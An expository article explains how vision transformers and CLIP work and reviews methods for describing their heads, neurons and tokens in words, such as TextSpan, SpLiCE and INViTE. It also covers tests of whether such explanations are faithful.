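# Explaining vision transformers and 3D models in natural language

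## What is explained, in what words, and what would make the explanation true

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and lets the vectors exchange information over many layers. Such networks classify photographs, match pictures with captions and supply the visual part of many larger systems. The numbers inside them are unlabelled, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, try to explain them in words. They might say that a neuron responds to striped fabric, that part of the network handles colour, or that a photograph got the label "ambulance" because of the lettering on the van. Others try the same with networks that take in three-dimensional data, such as laser scans or CT volumes. Such explanations are easy to produce but hard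 to check, and how to do either depends on how the network is built.

### Inside a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, already standard for language, to images with as few changes as possible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is cut into patches of 16 by 16, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In their Base model, a learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position to produce a patch token. The model also has a class token, which doesn't come from a patch. This token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches, and the final classifier uses only this token.

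The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers (24 in the Large model, 32 in the Huge one), each with an attention step and an MLP step. Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads run side by side, 12 per layer in the Base model, and each head derives three short vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head takes the dot product of each token's query with every token's key and turns the results into weights that sum to one,

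$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\right),$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the short vectors, here 64. Each token then receives an average of all the values under its own row of weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one token at a time. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of these through a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons.

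Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information, and found that the distance increases with depth. In the lowest layers, some heads already attend to most of the image, while others attend only to a small neighbourhood.

Neither step overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what the token already holds. Writing $z_\ell$ for the tokens after layer $\ell$, MSA for all the heads together and LN for a normalisation that rescales each vector, the two steps are

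$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They had small language models in mind, but a ViT makes the same additions, and so its final class token splits into parts. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives the split as

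$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l} c_{l,\text{MLP}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} c_{l,h,t},$$

where $c_{l,h,t}$ is the amount that head $h$ in layer $l$ wrote into the class token from token $t$. A head's part in this has two separable halves. In the example of *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), the attention weights route something from a patch showing an apple to the class token, while a second set of weights, fixed after training, determines what travels, such as redness.

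The sum is convenient, but it has three limitations. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside, arguing that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. The terms also include only direct contributions, so if an early head changes what a later head reads, the effect is counted in the later head's term. Finally, the split does not apply unchanged to ViT variants that restrict attention to windows or grids.

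### A space that images and texts share

Most methods for putting words to image models lean on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Their image encoder is either a ViT or a convolutional network (the older design, which slides small filters across a picture). Both encoders end in a linear map to vectors of equal length. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768, and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of these $N^2$ similarities, $N$ belong to true pairs, and the loss rewards the model for making those stand out. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, divided by a learned temperature $\tau$, the loss is

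$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the model matches image $i$ to its text, and the second how well it matches text $i$ to its image. This is called contrastive training because a pair counts as good only in comparison with the others in the batch.

An example with two-number vectors shows how CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with texts. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4) and the text "a photo of a dog" has the vector (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For "a photo of a lawn" at (5, 0), the similarity is 15/25 = 0.6. Dividing both similarities by 0.07, CLIP's initial temperature, and applying a softmax over the two texts gives "dog" a probability above 99 per cent.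 Radford and colleagues classify images this way, with the class names as texts. Their best model classified 76.2 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without training on its labelled examples.

That 99 per cent is relative to the candidate texts, and the calculation cannot detect when the right text is missing from the list. Single words can also be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and CLIP's text encoder cannot tell from the word "crane" alone which is meant. Radford and colleagues also found CLIP weak at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car. A method that takes its vocabulary from CLIP's embedding space probably has the same weaknesses.

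CLIP's shared image-text space is useful for explanation because parts of an image vector, as well as the whole, can be compared with text in it. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) projects the contribution of a single head or patch into this space and compares it with texts. A ViT trained only on class labels, or on images alone, has no such space, so it needs an aligner, a learned map from its own vectors into CLIP's.

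### Networks for three-dimensional data

A 3D object has no pixel grid, and designs differ mainly in what they use instead. A point cloud, the raw output of laser scanners and depth sensors, is a set of points with coordinates and sometimes colours. *An overview of 3D Vision-Language Models* (Lobo, Matias and colleagues, 2026) lists the main transformers for point clouds. Point-BERT and Point-MAE group neighbouring points and make each group a token, while Point Transformer computes attention within each point's neighbourhood.

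Multi-view transformers take several ordinary photographs of one scene and cut each into patches. Tokens attend within and across photographs, and the model outputs geometry such as depth maps and camera positions. Encoders for CT and MRI take a filled grid of small cubes, called voxels. They either cut the grid into blocks, as a ViT cuts an image into squares, or run three-dimensional filters over it.

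A 3D autoencoder compresses a shape into a code and rebuilds the shape from it, for instance as a function that gives the distance from any point in space to the surface. Generators produce new shapes. TRELLIS works from text or an image and can output several formats, while SAM 3D predicts geometry, texture and layout from a single photograph. One of TRELLIS's output formats is a set of 3D Gaussians, which are soft coloured blobs that a renderer blends into a picture. Each has a centre, a covariance that sets its extent and orientation, an opacity and a colour. A scene in this form is stored data, so it has no neurons or attention heads to describe.

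Researchers have linked many 3D representations to CLIP, so that typing "chair" picks out the chairs in a room. The results describe the room but don't explain how a network came to treat the matching points as a chair. Far less work exists on that question.

### A unit, a token or a prediction

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as a part of a network that can have its own meaning and that outputs one number per input. This covers neurons, directions in activation space, and features of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations in terms of a large learned dictionary). They leave out attention heads, whose output is a vector. Work on ViTs also describes heads, so the definition has to be broadened to include them, and scores designed for single numbers must be adapted for heads.

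A description of a unit is a general claim. Labeling a neuron "dog" means that it is active for dogs in any image. A description of a token applies only to one position in one image at one layer. For example, a token that began as a patch of ear might best match "fur" in an early layer and "spaniel" near the end. A description of a prediction explains a single output, such as why the model labeled a particular photograph "spaniel". It can be true even if no unit has a matching description. The dog's collar may have led the model to choose "spaniel", for instance, although no single unit detects collars.

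### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their clearest example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. Its comments will sound right because it was trained to produce text that does, but nothing ties them to how the other model made its decisions.

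Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human raters should have no part in judging faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's inner workings would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

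They also expect no explanation to be completely faithful, since each one simplifies, so they ask for faithfulness to be graded by degree rather than judged as yes or no. Six years later, there is no single measure for this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without saying which test was used.

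### Four tests on one unit

Take a unit in a ViT that somebody has labelled "dog" and that really responds to grass. Suppose the test set has 100 images.

| Image shows | Number | Unit active |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 40 | yes |
| Dog indoors | 10 | no |
| Grass without a dog | 10 | yes |
| Neither | 40 | no |

Fit is how well a description predicts which inputs activate the unit. One common score, intersection over union, divides the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. For "dog" that is 40/60, or 0.67, and for "grass" it is 50/50, or 1. Fit can therefore expose the error, but only if "grass" was among the candidates. If it was not, 0.67 looks fairly good, and a person looking through the unit's 50 active images would see a dog in 40 of them. The two labels would have scored the same if every dog in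 the collection had stood on grass and every image with grass had included a dog.

The test of input cause breaks such ties by changing the picture. If the unit responds to the lawn rather than the dog, it stays active when the dog is erased and stops responding when the lawn is replaced with sand. *LINE* (2026) reports an experiment like this on the last pooling layer of a ResNet50, a convolutional network. A generative image model removed the labelled object from scenes in the Places365 dataset while keeping the rest of the scene. The editing sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so an unexpected activation could mean either a wrong label or a faulty edit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) instead constructs new inputs from the hypothesised concept and checks whether the neuron responds.

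An explanation can also describe a unit's effect on the model's output. The simplest tool for measuring this effect is ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or, slightly better, with its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces the activation with one saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with an activation taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Unlike these two tools, a linear probe does not intervene on the network. It is a simple classifier trained on frozen activations, and it shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

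If the network has learned that lawns often appear with dogs, ablating the grass unit lowers the score for "dog", just as the wrong label predicts. The unit then both detects grass and promotes "dog", and a one-word label cannot describe both. Oikarinen and colleagues score only input-based explanations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, considers output-side tests the most rigorous, such as artificially activating a feature to see whether the output changes as the description predicts.

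When disabling a part of a model has a weak effect, the result is harder to interpret than a strong effect, because other parts may take over. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this happening with backup heads in language models, which one study found made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The direction of patching determines whether an experiment tests necessity or sufficiency, and neither implies the other. Inserting activations from an altered input into a normal run tests whether a part is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

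Coverage is the share of the model's computation that the described units account for. Even if someone corrects a unit's label to "grass" and the new label passes every test above, the unit may account for only a fiftieth of the "dog" score, with the rest coming from units that nobody has described.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests together in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They studied how OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP, recognises ideas such as "angry" in simple icons. They approximated each MLP layer with a sparse set of features and named the features by correlating their activity with a language model's notes on what each icon shows, which measures how well the names fit. Then they added noise to the features on the strongest paths to the output. At one of the higher noise levels, disturbing half of the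 total flow cut the probability of the correct concept roughly sevenfold, while a matched random control had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the features affect the output, but not that their names are right, since the noise would have done the same damage under any label. In the test of coverage, the traced paths nearly restored the output once the researchers added back 3 to 4 per cent of the strongly active features outside them. Random paths of the same size failed even with all the outside features restored. The researchers call the result an approximation and caution that the model may behave differently on photographs, which are more cluttered than icons.

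## Splitting a CLIP image vector into parts that text can name

CLIP's image vector is the final class token after one more linear map. Since that token is a running sum, the image vector is a sum as well, and researchers can compare each of its terms with text separately. Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt turned this into a method in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, and much later work on CLIP's attention heads starts from it. The linear map $P$ into the shared text-image space applies to each term in turn: the starting value, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. From position $i$, head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes

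$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ before layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to token $i$ in head $h$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the fixed matrix that determines what the head passes on. Summing the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ over all positions $i$ gives the contribution of one head, and summing them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of one image position.

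A dot product with a text vector distributes over the sum, so the score for "a photo of a dog" is the sum of one number per head, or one per patch. The normalisation before $P$ complicates this slightly. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measure its mean and spread on the given image, fold the scaling into $P$ and divide the constant remainder equally among the terms. The sum stays exact, but the size of each term depends on a scaling factor computed from the whole token.

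### Which layers write the output

A ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, too many to describe one by one, so the researchers first looked for the terms in the sum that matter. They replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured how well CLIP still classified those images without task-specific training. They tested the OpenCLIP models ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

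Replacing the direct contributions of all MLP layers with their averages lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.22 to 67.04 per cent in ViT-B/16, from 75.25 to 74.12 in ViT-L/14 and from 77.95 to 76.30 in ViT-H/14. Doing the same for every attention layer except the last four also had little effect, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically. The rest of the analysis therefore covers only the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14.

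Replacing an MLP layer's term in the final sum with its average does not change what the layer passes to later attention layers, so a small drop does not show that the layer is unimportant.

### TextSpan

A single head produces a different vector for every image. TextSpan, the labelling algorithm, looks for a short list of sentences that captures how these vectors vary:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's contribution to each.
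2. Encode a pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder and project them onto the space that the head's contributions span.
3. Take the dot product of each sentence with every recorded contribution, and keep the sentence whose dot products have the highest variance.
4. Remove the direction of that sentence from all the contributions and all the remaining sentences, then return to step 3 until the list is long enough.

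The algorithm uses variance because a head that writes the same vector for every image doesn't help distinguish images. The removal in step 4 stops it from choosing "a red wall" and then "a crimson wall" to account for the same variance. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) identifies TextSpan as a slightly modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm.

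A small example shows both steps, the splitting and the labelling. Suppose the shared space has only two dimensions, with "a red object" at (1, 0) and "a photo of a beach" at (0.6, 0.8). Three heads make these contributions to three images:

| Head | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Variance along "red" | Variance along "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2.67 | 0.96 |
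| B | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | 0 | 1.71 |
| C | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | 0.67 | 1.31 |

For image 1, the head outputs add up to (4, 3). The dot product with "red" is 4, with 3 from head A and 1 from head C. The dot product with "beach" is 4.8, with 1.8 from A, 1.6 from B and 1.4 from C. Head A contributes the most to "beach", even though it writes only along the red axis, because the two text vectors overlap.

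TextSpan avoids that mistake. It labels A "red", and removing that direction leaves nothing of A. For head B, step 2 first projects both texts onto the second axis, the only one along which B writes. "Red" becomes zero and "beach" becomes (0, 0.8), so B gets the label "beach", and removing that direction leaves nothing of B. The label accounts for all of B's variance even though the full vector for "beach" also points partly along the red axis. The pool has no sentence at (0, 1), which would have matched B exactly.

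### What the heads write, and how good the evidence is

The real pool had 3,498 sentences. ChatGPT wrote general image descriptions, and the researchers then asked for more examples of patterns that they had noticed, such as colours and letters. Some of the resulting lists are strikingly uniform:

| Layer and head | Some of the top descriptions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | shapes |
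| 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", the same for F and D | letters |
| 21, head 11 | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | places |
| 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" | counting |
| 20, head 3 | "Image snapped in Spain", "An image of a Preschool Teacher", "A breeze" | none apparent |

People assigned the roles in the last column by reading the lists. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan does not assign concept labels, and proposes a score for how consistently a head's texts match an assigned label. The list for the "counting" head, for example, mixes quantities of people with numerals. A head could produce that list without counting anything, so the label may not describe what the head does.

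With 60 sentences per head, and everything outside the 64 heads replaced by its average, ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77 per cent on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each head in this model writes into a space of only 64 dimensions, and any 60 independent directions would cover nearly all of it. The comparison across list lengths is more informative, because ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every length from 10 to 60.

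*From Weights to Concepts* offers better support, using a method that needs no images. It splits each head's matrix $W_{VO}$ into singular vectors, the separate directions in which the head can write, and fits each one with a few phrases from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts. It covers the same four layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 as TextSpan, so the two sets of results can be compared. For head 7 in layer 22, TextSpan lists winter, spring blooms and autumn leaves, and the weight-based method matches the strongest singular vector with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 in layer 20, TextSpan finds pairs and trios of people, and the weight-based method gives "two girls" and "comedy duos". *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also notes that a separate study by Basile and colleagues found letter-reading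 heads in CLIP's late layers. But TextSpan and the weight-based method both name directions with CLIP's own text encoder, so both would share the encoder's mistakes.

Assigning each head a single role may be too coarse. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that there are far fewer heads than concepts, so each head must encode several. It therefore splits the output of the convolutional version of CLIP into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head.

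To test whether the heads' roles predict their effect on the output, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds placed on water or land backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land. They chose the location heads by reading their descriptions, replaced each head's direct contribution with its average, and measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

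| Accuracy on the worst group, per cent | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads kept | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

Removing the named heads helps most in ViT-L/14, the model whose descriptions the researchers published in full. Even there, the lucky random draw accounts for 10 of the 25 points gained, and in the largest model the gain is only about 6 points. *From Weights to Concepts* repeated the test on OpenCLIP, setting heads to zero instead of their average. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.9 to 68.0 per cent. Deleting only the singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds brought it to 70.6 per cent. The location heads as a group therefore carry background information that affects the classification. Neither experiment tests whether any one sentence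 describes its head correctly.

Splitting the vector by image position gives a heatmap, in which each patch's value is the dot product of its contribution with the vector for a text such as "An image of a dog". Thresholding the map separates object from background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, against 70.3 per cent for GradCAM, the best of the older heatmap methods on that measure. Splitting by both head and position can show which part of an image a label comes from. One head in layer 22 matched a picture to "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible lay on the Eiffel Tower. But the segmentation score measures only how well a map covers the object, so a map can score badly even if it shows correctly what the model relied on. If CLIP recognised a boat by the water around it, for example, a faithful map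 would highlight the water.

### Neurons that act through later heads

The small direct effect of the MLP layers leaves open what their neurons do. In the follow-up, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced a longer path, in which a neuron changes a token and later attention heads carry the change to the output. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}$ on token $i$ and writes along its fixed output vector $w^{l,n}$, its second-order effect is

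$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \left(p_i^{l,n}(I)\; \alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\right)\left(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right).$$

The first bracket changes with the image, while the second depends only on the weights. Suppose the neuron's activation on a patch is 5, and a later head gives that patch 0.2 of the class token's attention. The route through that patch and head then adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 times the fixed vector in the second bracket.

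Most measurements come from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, with averages computed over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. The neurons with the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10 of 12, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. A single neuron's effect matters for fewer than 2 per cent of images, since replacing it with its average on all other images barely changes accuracy. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, the drops in accuracy were smaller and spread over more layers.

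Switching a neuron off measures its total indirect effect, but other parts of the network can compensate for the loss. Averaging out the indirect effects of all neurons in layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3 per cent, while averaging out their second-order effects left it at 29.6 per cent. The second-order effects are also simpler. Their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most, explains 48.2 per cent of their variance, compared with 11.0 per cent for indirect effects.

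Gandelsman and colleagues therefore approximate each neuron by one direction,

$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\, r_n^l + b_n^l,$$

where $r_n^l$ is the principal component, $x_n^l(I)$ its strength on the image and $b_n^l$ a constant. Half of the variance is missing from this approximation, yet using it for every neuron in a layer hardly lowers accuracy. Since $r_n^l$ lies in the shared space, the researchers can write it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors.

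The texts for a neuron often have little to do with one another. One neuron in layer 9 got "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet" from a pool of common words, and a stretch limousine and the neck folds of a bullmastiff from a pool of longer descriptions. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. It takes 128 texts per neuron to approach the original accuracy, whereas the published examples show four.

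Polysemantic neurons suggest ways to fool CLIP, and trying them is a harder test of the neuron descriptions. The researchers looked for words that share neurons with a wrong class, had a language model put them into captions for the right class, and generated images from the captions. On average, CLIP mistook 22.7% of the dog images made this way for deer. The rate was 6.3% with words from the neurons' indirect effects, 3.3% with words chosen for their similarity to the classes, and 0.3% with words from random neurons. For ships mistaken for trucks, the rate was 5.7%, and the alternatives never worked. The descriptions can therefore predict some errors that simpler ways of choosing words miss, though most of the images did not fool CLIP.

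The formula includes what later heads pass on from a neuron, but omits the neuron's effect on their queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend. It also omits interactions between neurons.

### SpLiCE: the whole vector as a sum of words

A user who only wants to know what an image vector contains can skip the heads and neurons and decompose the output directly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, do this with a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all frequent in the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset of image-text pairs. With the text vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$ and the image vector $z$, SpLiCE solves

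$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The first term makes the weighted sum of words resemble the image vector. The second penalises the total weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The settings in the experiments left 5 to 20 words per image. Weights cannot be negative because "minus tiger", for example, has no clear meaning. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, SpLiCE returns "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which describe the breed fairly well.

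The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts roughly linearly. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. On ImageNet, the best weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors used weights of 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the combined image's vector.

Studies differ on how much of CLIP's information SpLiCE preserves. In the original experiments on OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, the rebuilt vectors kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the originals was often no better than with a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to non-semantic "noise" in CLIP. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss. On CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy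 fell from 61.9 to 42.9 per cent, and SpLiCE scored 51.3 per cent on a measure of how well the rebuilt vectors preserve CLIP's own predictions. Some of this loss probably comes from the vocabulary, since two words cannot express "red-breasted merganser", and Bhalla and colleagues found that adding the class names helped considerably. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which uses SpLiCE as a baseline for its own decomposition, found that vectors from ViT-L/14 are harder to rebuild than those from ViT-B/32 with the same number of concepts.

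SpLiCE is useful for auditing data. It listed "swimwear" and "bra" among the top ten concepts for the class "woman" in CIFAR100, a set of small labelled images, and a manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partially undressed. The evidence that SpLiCE explains what CLIP computes is weaker. When the researchers set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on photographs of faces, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy at classifying gender fell by one point. Because this edit changes the rebuilt vector, it shows that the words carry the expected information there, but not which parts of CLIP put that information into the original vector.

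### The gap between image and text vectors

All these methods compare image vectors with text vectors as if both filled the same space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that in CLIP they occupy two completely separate regions, a phenomenon known as the modality gap. A common measure, set out in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector,

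$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i \right\rVert_2,$$

where every image vector $v_i$ and text vector $t_i$ has length 1.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the start of training, when each randomly initialised encoder already maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and argues that the contrastive loss then preserves the separation. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) disputes this because a gap emerged even in models that started without one. It also finds that only a few dimensions drive the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim and Murphy, 2024) reports a gap even when both encoders received the same kind of data, which suggests that the loss causes it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews these accounts and concludes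 that a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

The gap affects SpLiCE more than TextSpan. TextSpan depends on how dot products vary across images, so a constant offset in the image vectors cancels out. SpLiCE builds an image vector out of text vectors, so it must correct for the offset. It subtracts the average image vector from the image vectors and the average concept vector from the word vectors, then adds the image average back at the end. Without this correction, SpLiCE is less accurate and its words are less relevant.

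Subtracting averages moves the image and text regions together, but their shapes still differ. Peirone and colleagues argue that this difference prevents image vectors from being fully reconstructed from text. Their method, GRACE, instead rotates the text vectors and learns weights that preserve the similarities between images, without requiring each rebuilt vector to match its original. On ImageNet it reached 48.0 per cent accuracy. It scored 60.2 for preserving CLIP's predictions, higher than SpLiCE. GRACE has to train on images first, and some of its words are associations rather than descriptions. For example, its strongest concept for rickshaws is "tokyo".

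### What CLIP's text encoder fails to distinguish

A better vocabulary cannot help when the text encoder gives different sentences nearly the same vector. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested 5,000 pairs such as "bird" and "swamp" and found that CLIP-type encoders place the vector for the joint phrase close to the sum of the vectors for its two words. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews the resulting failures. On Winoground, a benchmark where two captions use the same words in a different order, CLIP-style models match captions to images only slightly better than chance. They also do badly on spatial relations and are unreliable on negation.

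*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measures how much information is lost in CLIP's text vector. The experiment changes one word in a caption, trains a probe to recover the new word from the vector, and compares it with a probe that receives only word counts. The vector keeps 94 per cent of the signal in the word counts for colours, but only 19 per cent for spatial relations. When two things swap places in a caption, a probe distinguishes the two versions only 57.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) studies which attribute belongs to which object, and traces the failure to the comparison between image and text rather than to either encoder alone. Both results may hold, since they concern different kinds of structure, but either is a problem for a method that names image parts by comparing them with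 text.

The lists of head roles can therefore miss roles whose descriptions depend on word order. They include colours, places, letters and shapes, which a few words can express in any order. If a head in CLIP recorded that a cup is to the left of a plate, TextSpan would probably label it with cups and plates, or with nothing coherent, and a larger pool of sentences would not change that.

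## Giving words to intermediate tokens and to models trained without text

CLIP's training compares text only with the final image vector. TextSpan can describe attention heads because they add directly to that vector. A patch token halfway through the network still has to pass through several layers, so comparing it with text is not very informative. A ViT trained without captions, such as the self-supervised DINO, has no text encoder. In both cases, researchers first have to map the vector into a space shared with text, and each method relies on an assumption about what the mapping preserves.

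### Sending a single CLIP token to the last layer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, use CLIP's own remaining layers to move the token. Their method later became known as INViTE. To describe a token at layer $i$, they run it through the later layers on its own. The MLPs and normalisations already work on one token at a time, so they stay. Attention mixes tokens, so the method drops the queries and keys and keeps only the linear map $f_V$ that produces the values:

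$$h'_k = f_V(\mathrm{LN}(h_{k-1})) + h_{k-1}, \qquad h_k = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_k)) + h'_k.$$

This amounts to making the token give all its attention to itself. The nearest text to the resulting vector becomes the description.

The method assumes that a token keeps its meaning if it receives no information from other tokens. CLIP's later layers did not process such isolated tokens in training, so their output may drift away from the vectors that match text. Chen and colleagues found that adding a little random noise after each layer improved their editing experiments, and they suggest that the noise counteracts this drift. In normal use, CLIP discards its final patch tokens and keeps only the class token, so the description gives the meaning a patch token would have as a final output, which may differ from what the class token takes from it.

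Chen and colleagues tested the words on CLIP ViT-B/32. Their main test used 3,297 photographs from VAW, a dataset with outlined objects and attributes. They masked the object that a token's description named and measured how far that description moved in the token's ranking of texts. It moved 40 to 120 per cent further than with random masks of the same total area, so the named objects do influence the tokens. For tokens described as a labelled object, they also used attention weights to find the part of the image each token had drawn on most. More than three quarters of that part lay inside the box around the object far more often than for random masks. This second test left out tokens with other descriptions, so it does not show what share of all tokens receive a sensible description.

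They then edited tokens chosen by their descriptions and checked the model's prediction. In two experiments, they pasted a misleading word onto the picture and then zeroed the tokens described as text. In another, they replaced "car" tokens in satellite images of highways with "plane" tokens from images of airports.

| Desired prediction, per cent of images | No edit | Random tokens | Tokens chosen by description | The same, with noise |
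|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest images with the word "ocean" | 1 | 17 | 98 | 98 |
| ImageNet images with a wrong class name | 54.0 | 51.8 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Highway images turned into "airport" | 0 | 18 | 73 | 95 |

With noise, the forest edit removed about half a token per layer on average, and the highway edit replaced about two. Such small edits would be unlikely to work if the descriptions picked the wrong tokens. But this evidence covers only a few words for conspicuous things. It doesn't cover the whole sentences about farm animals enjoying their grass that are also among the published examples.

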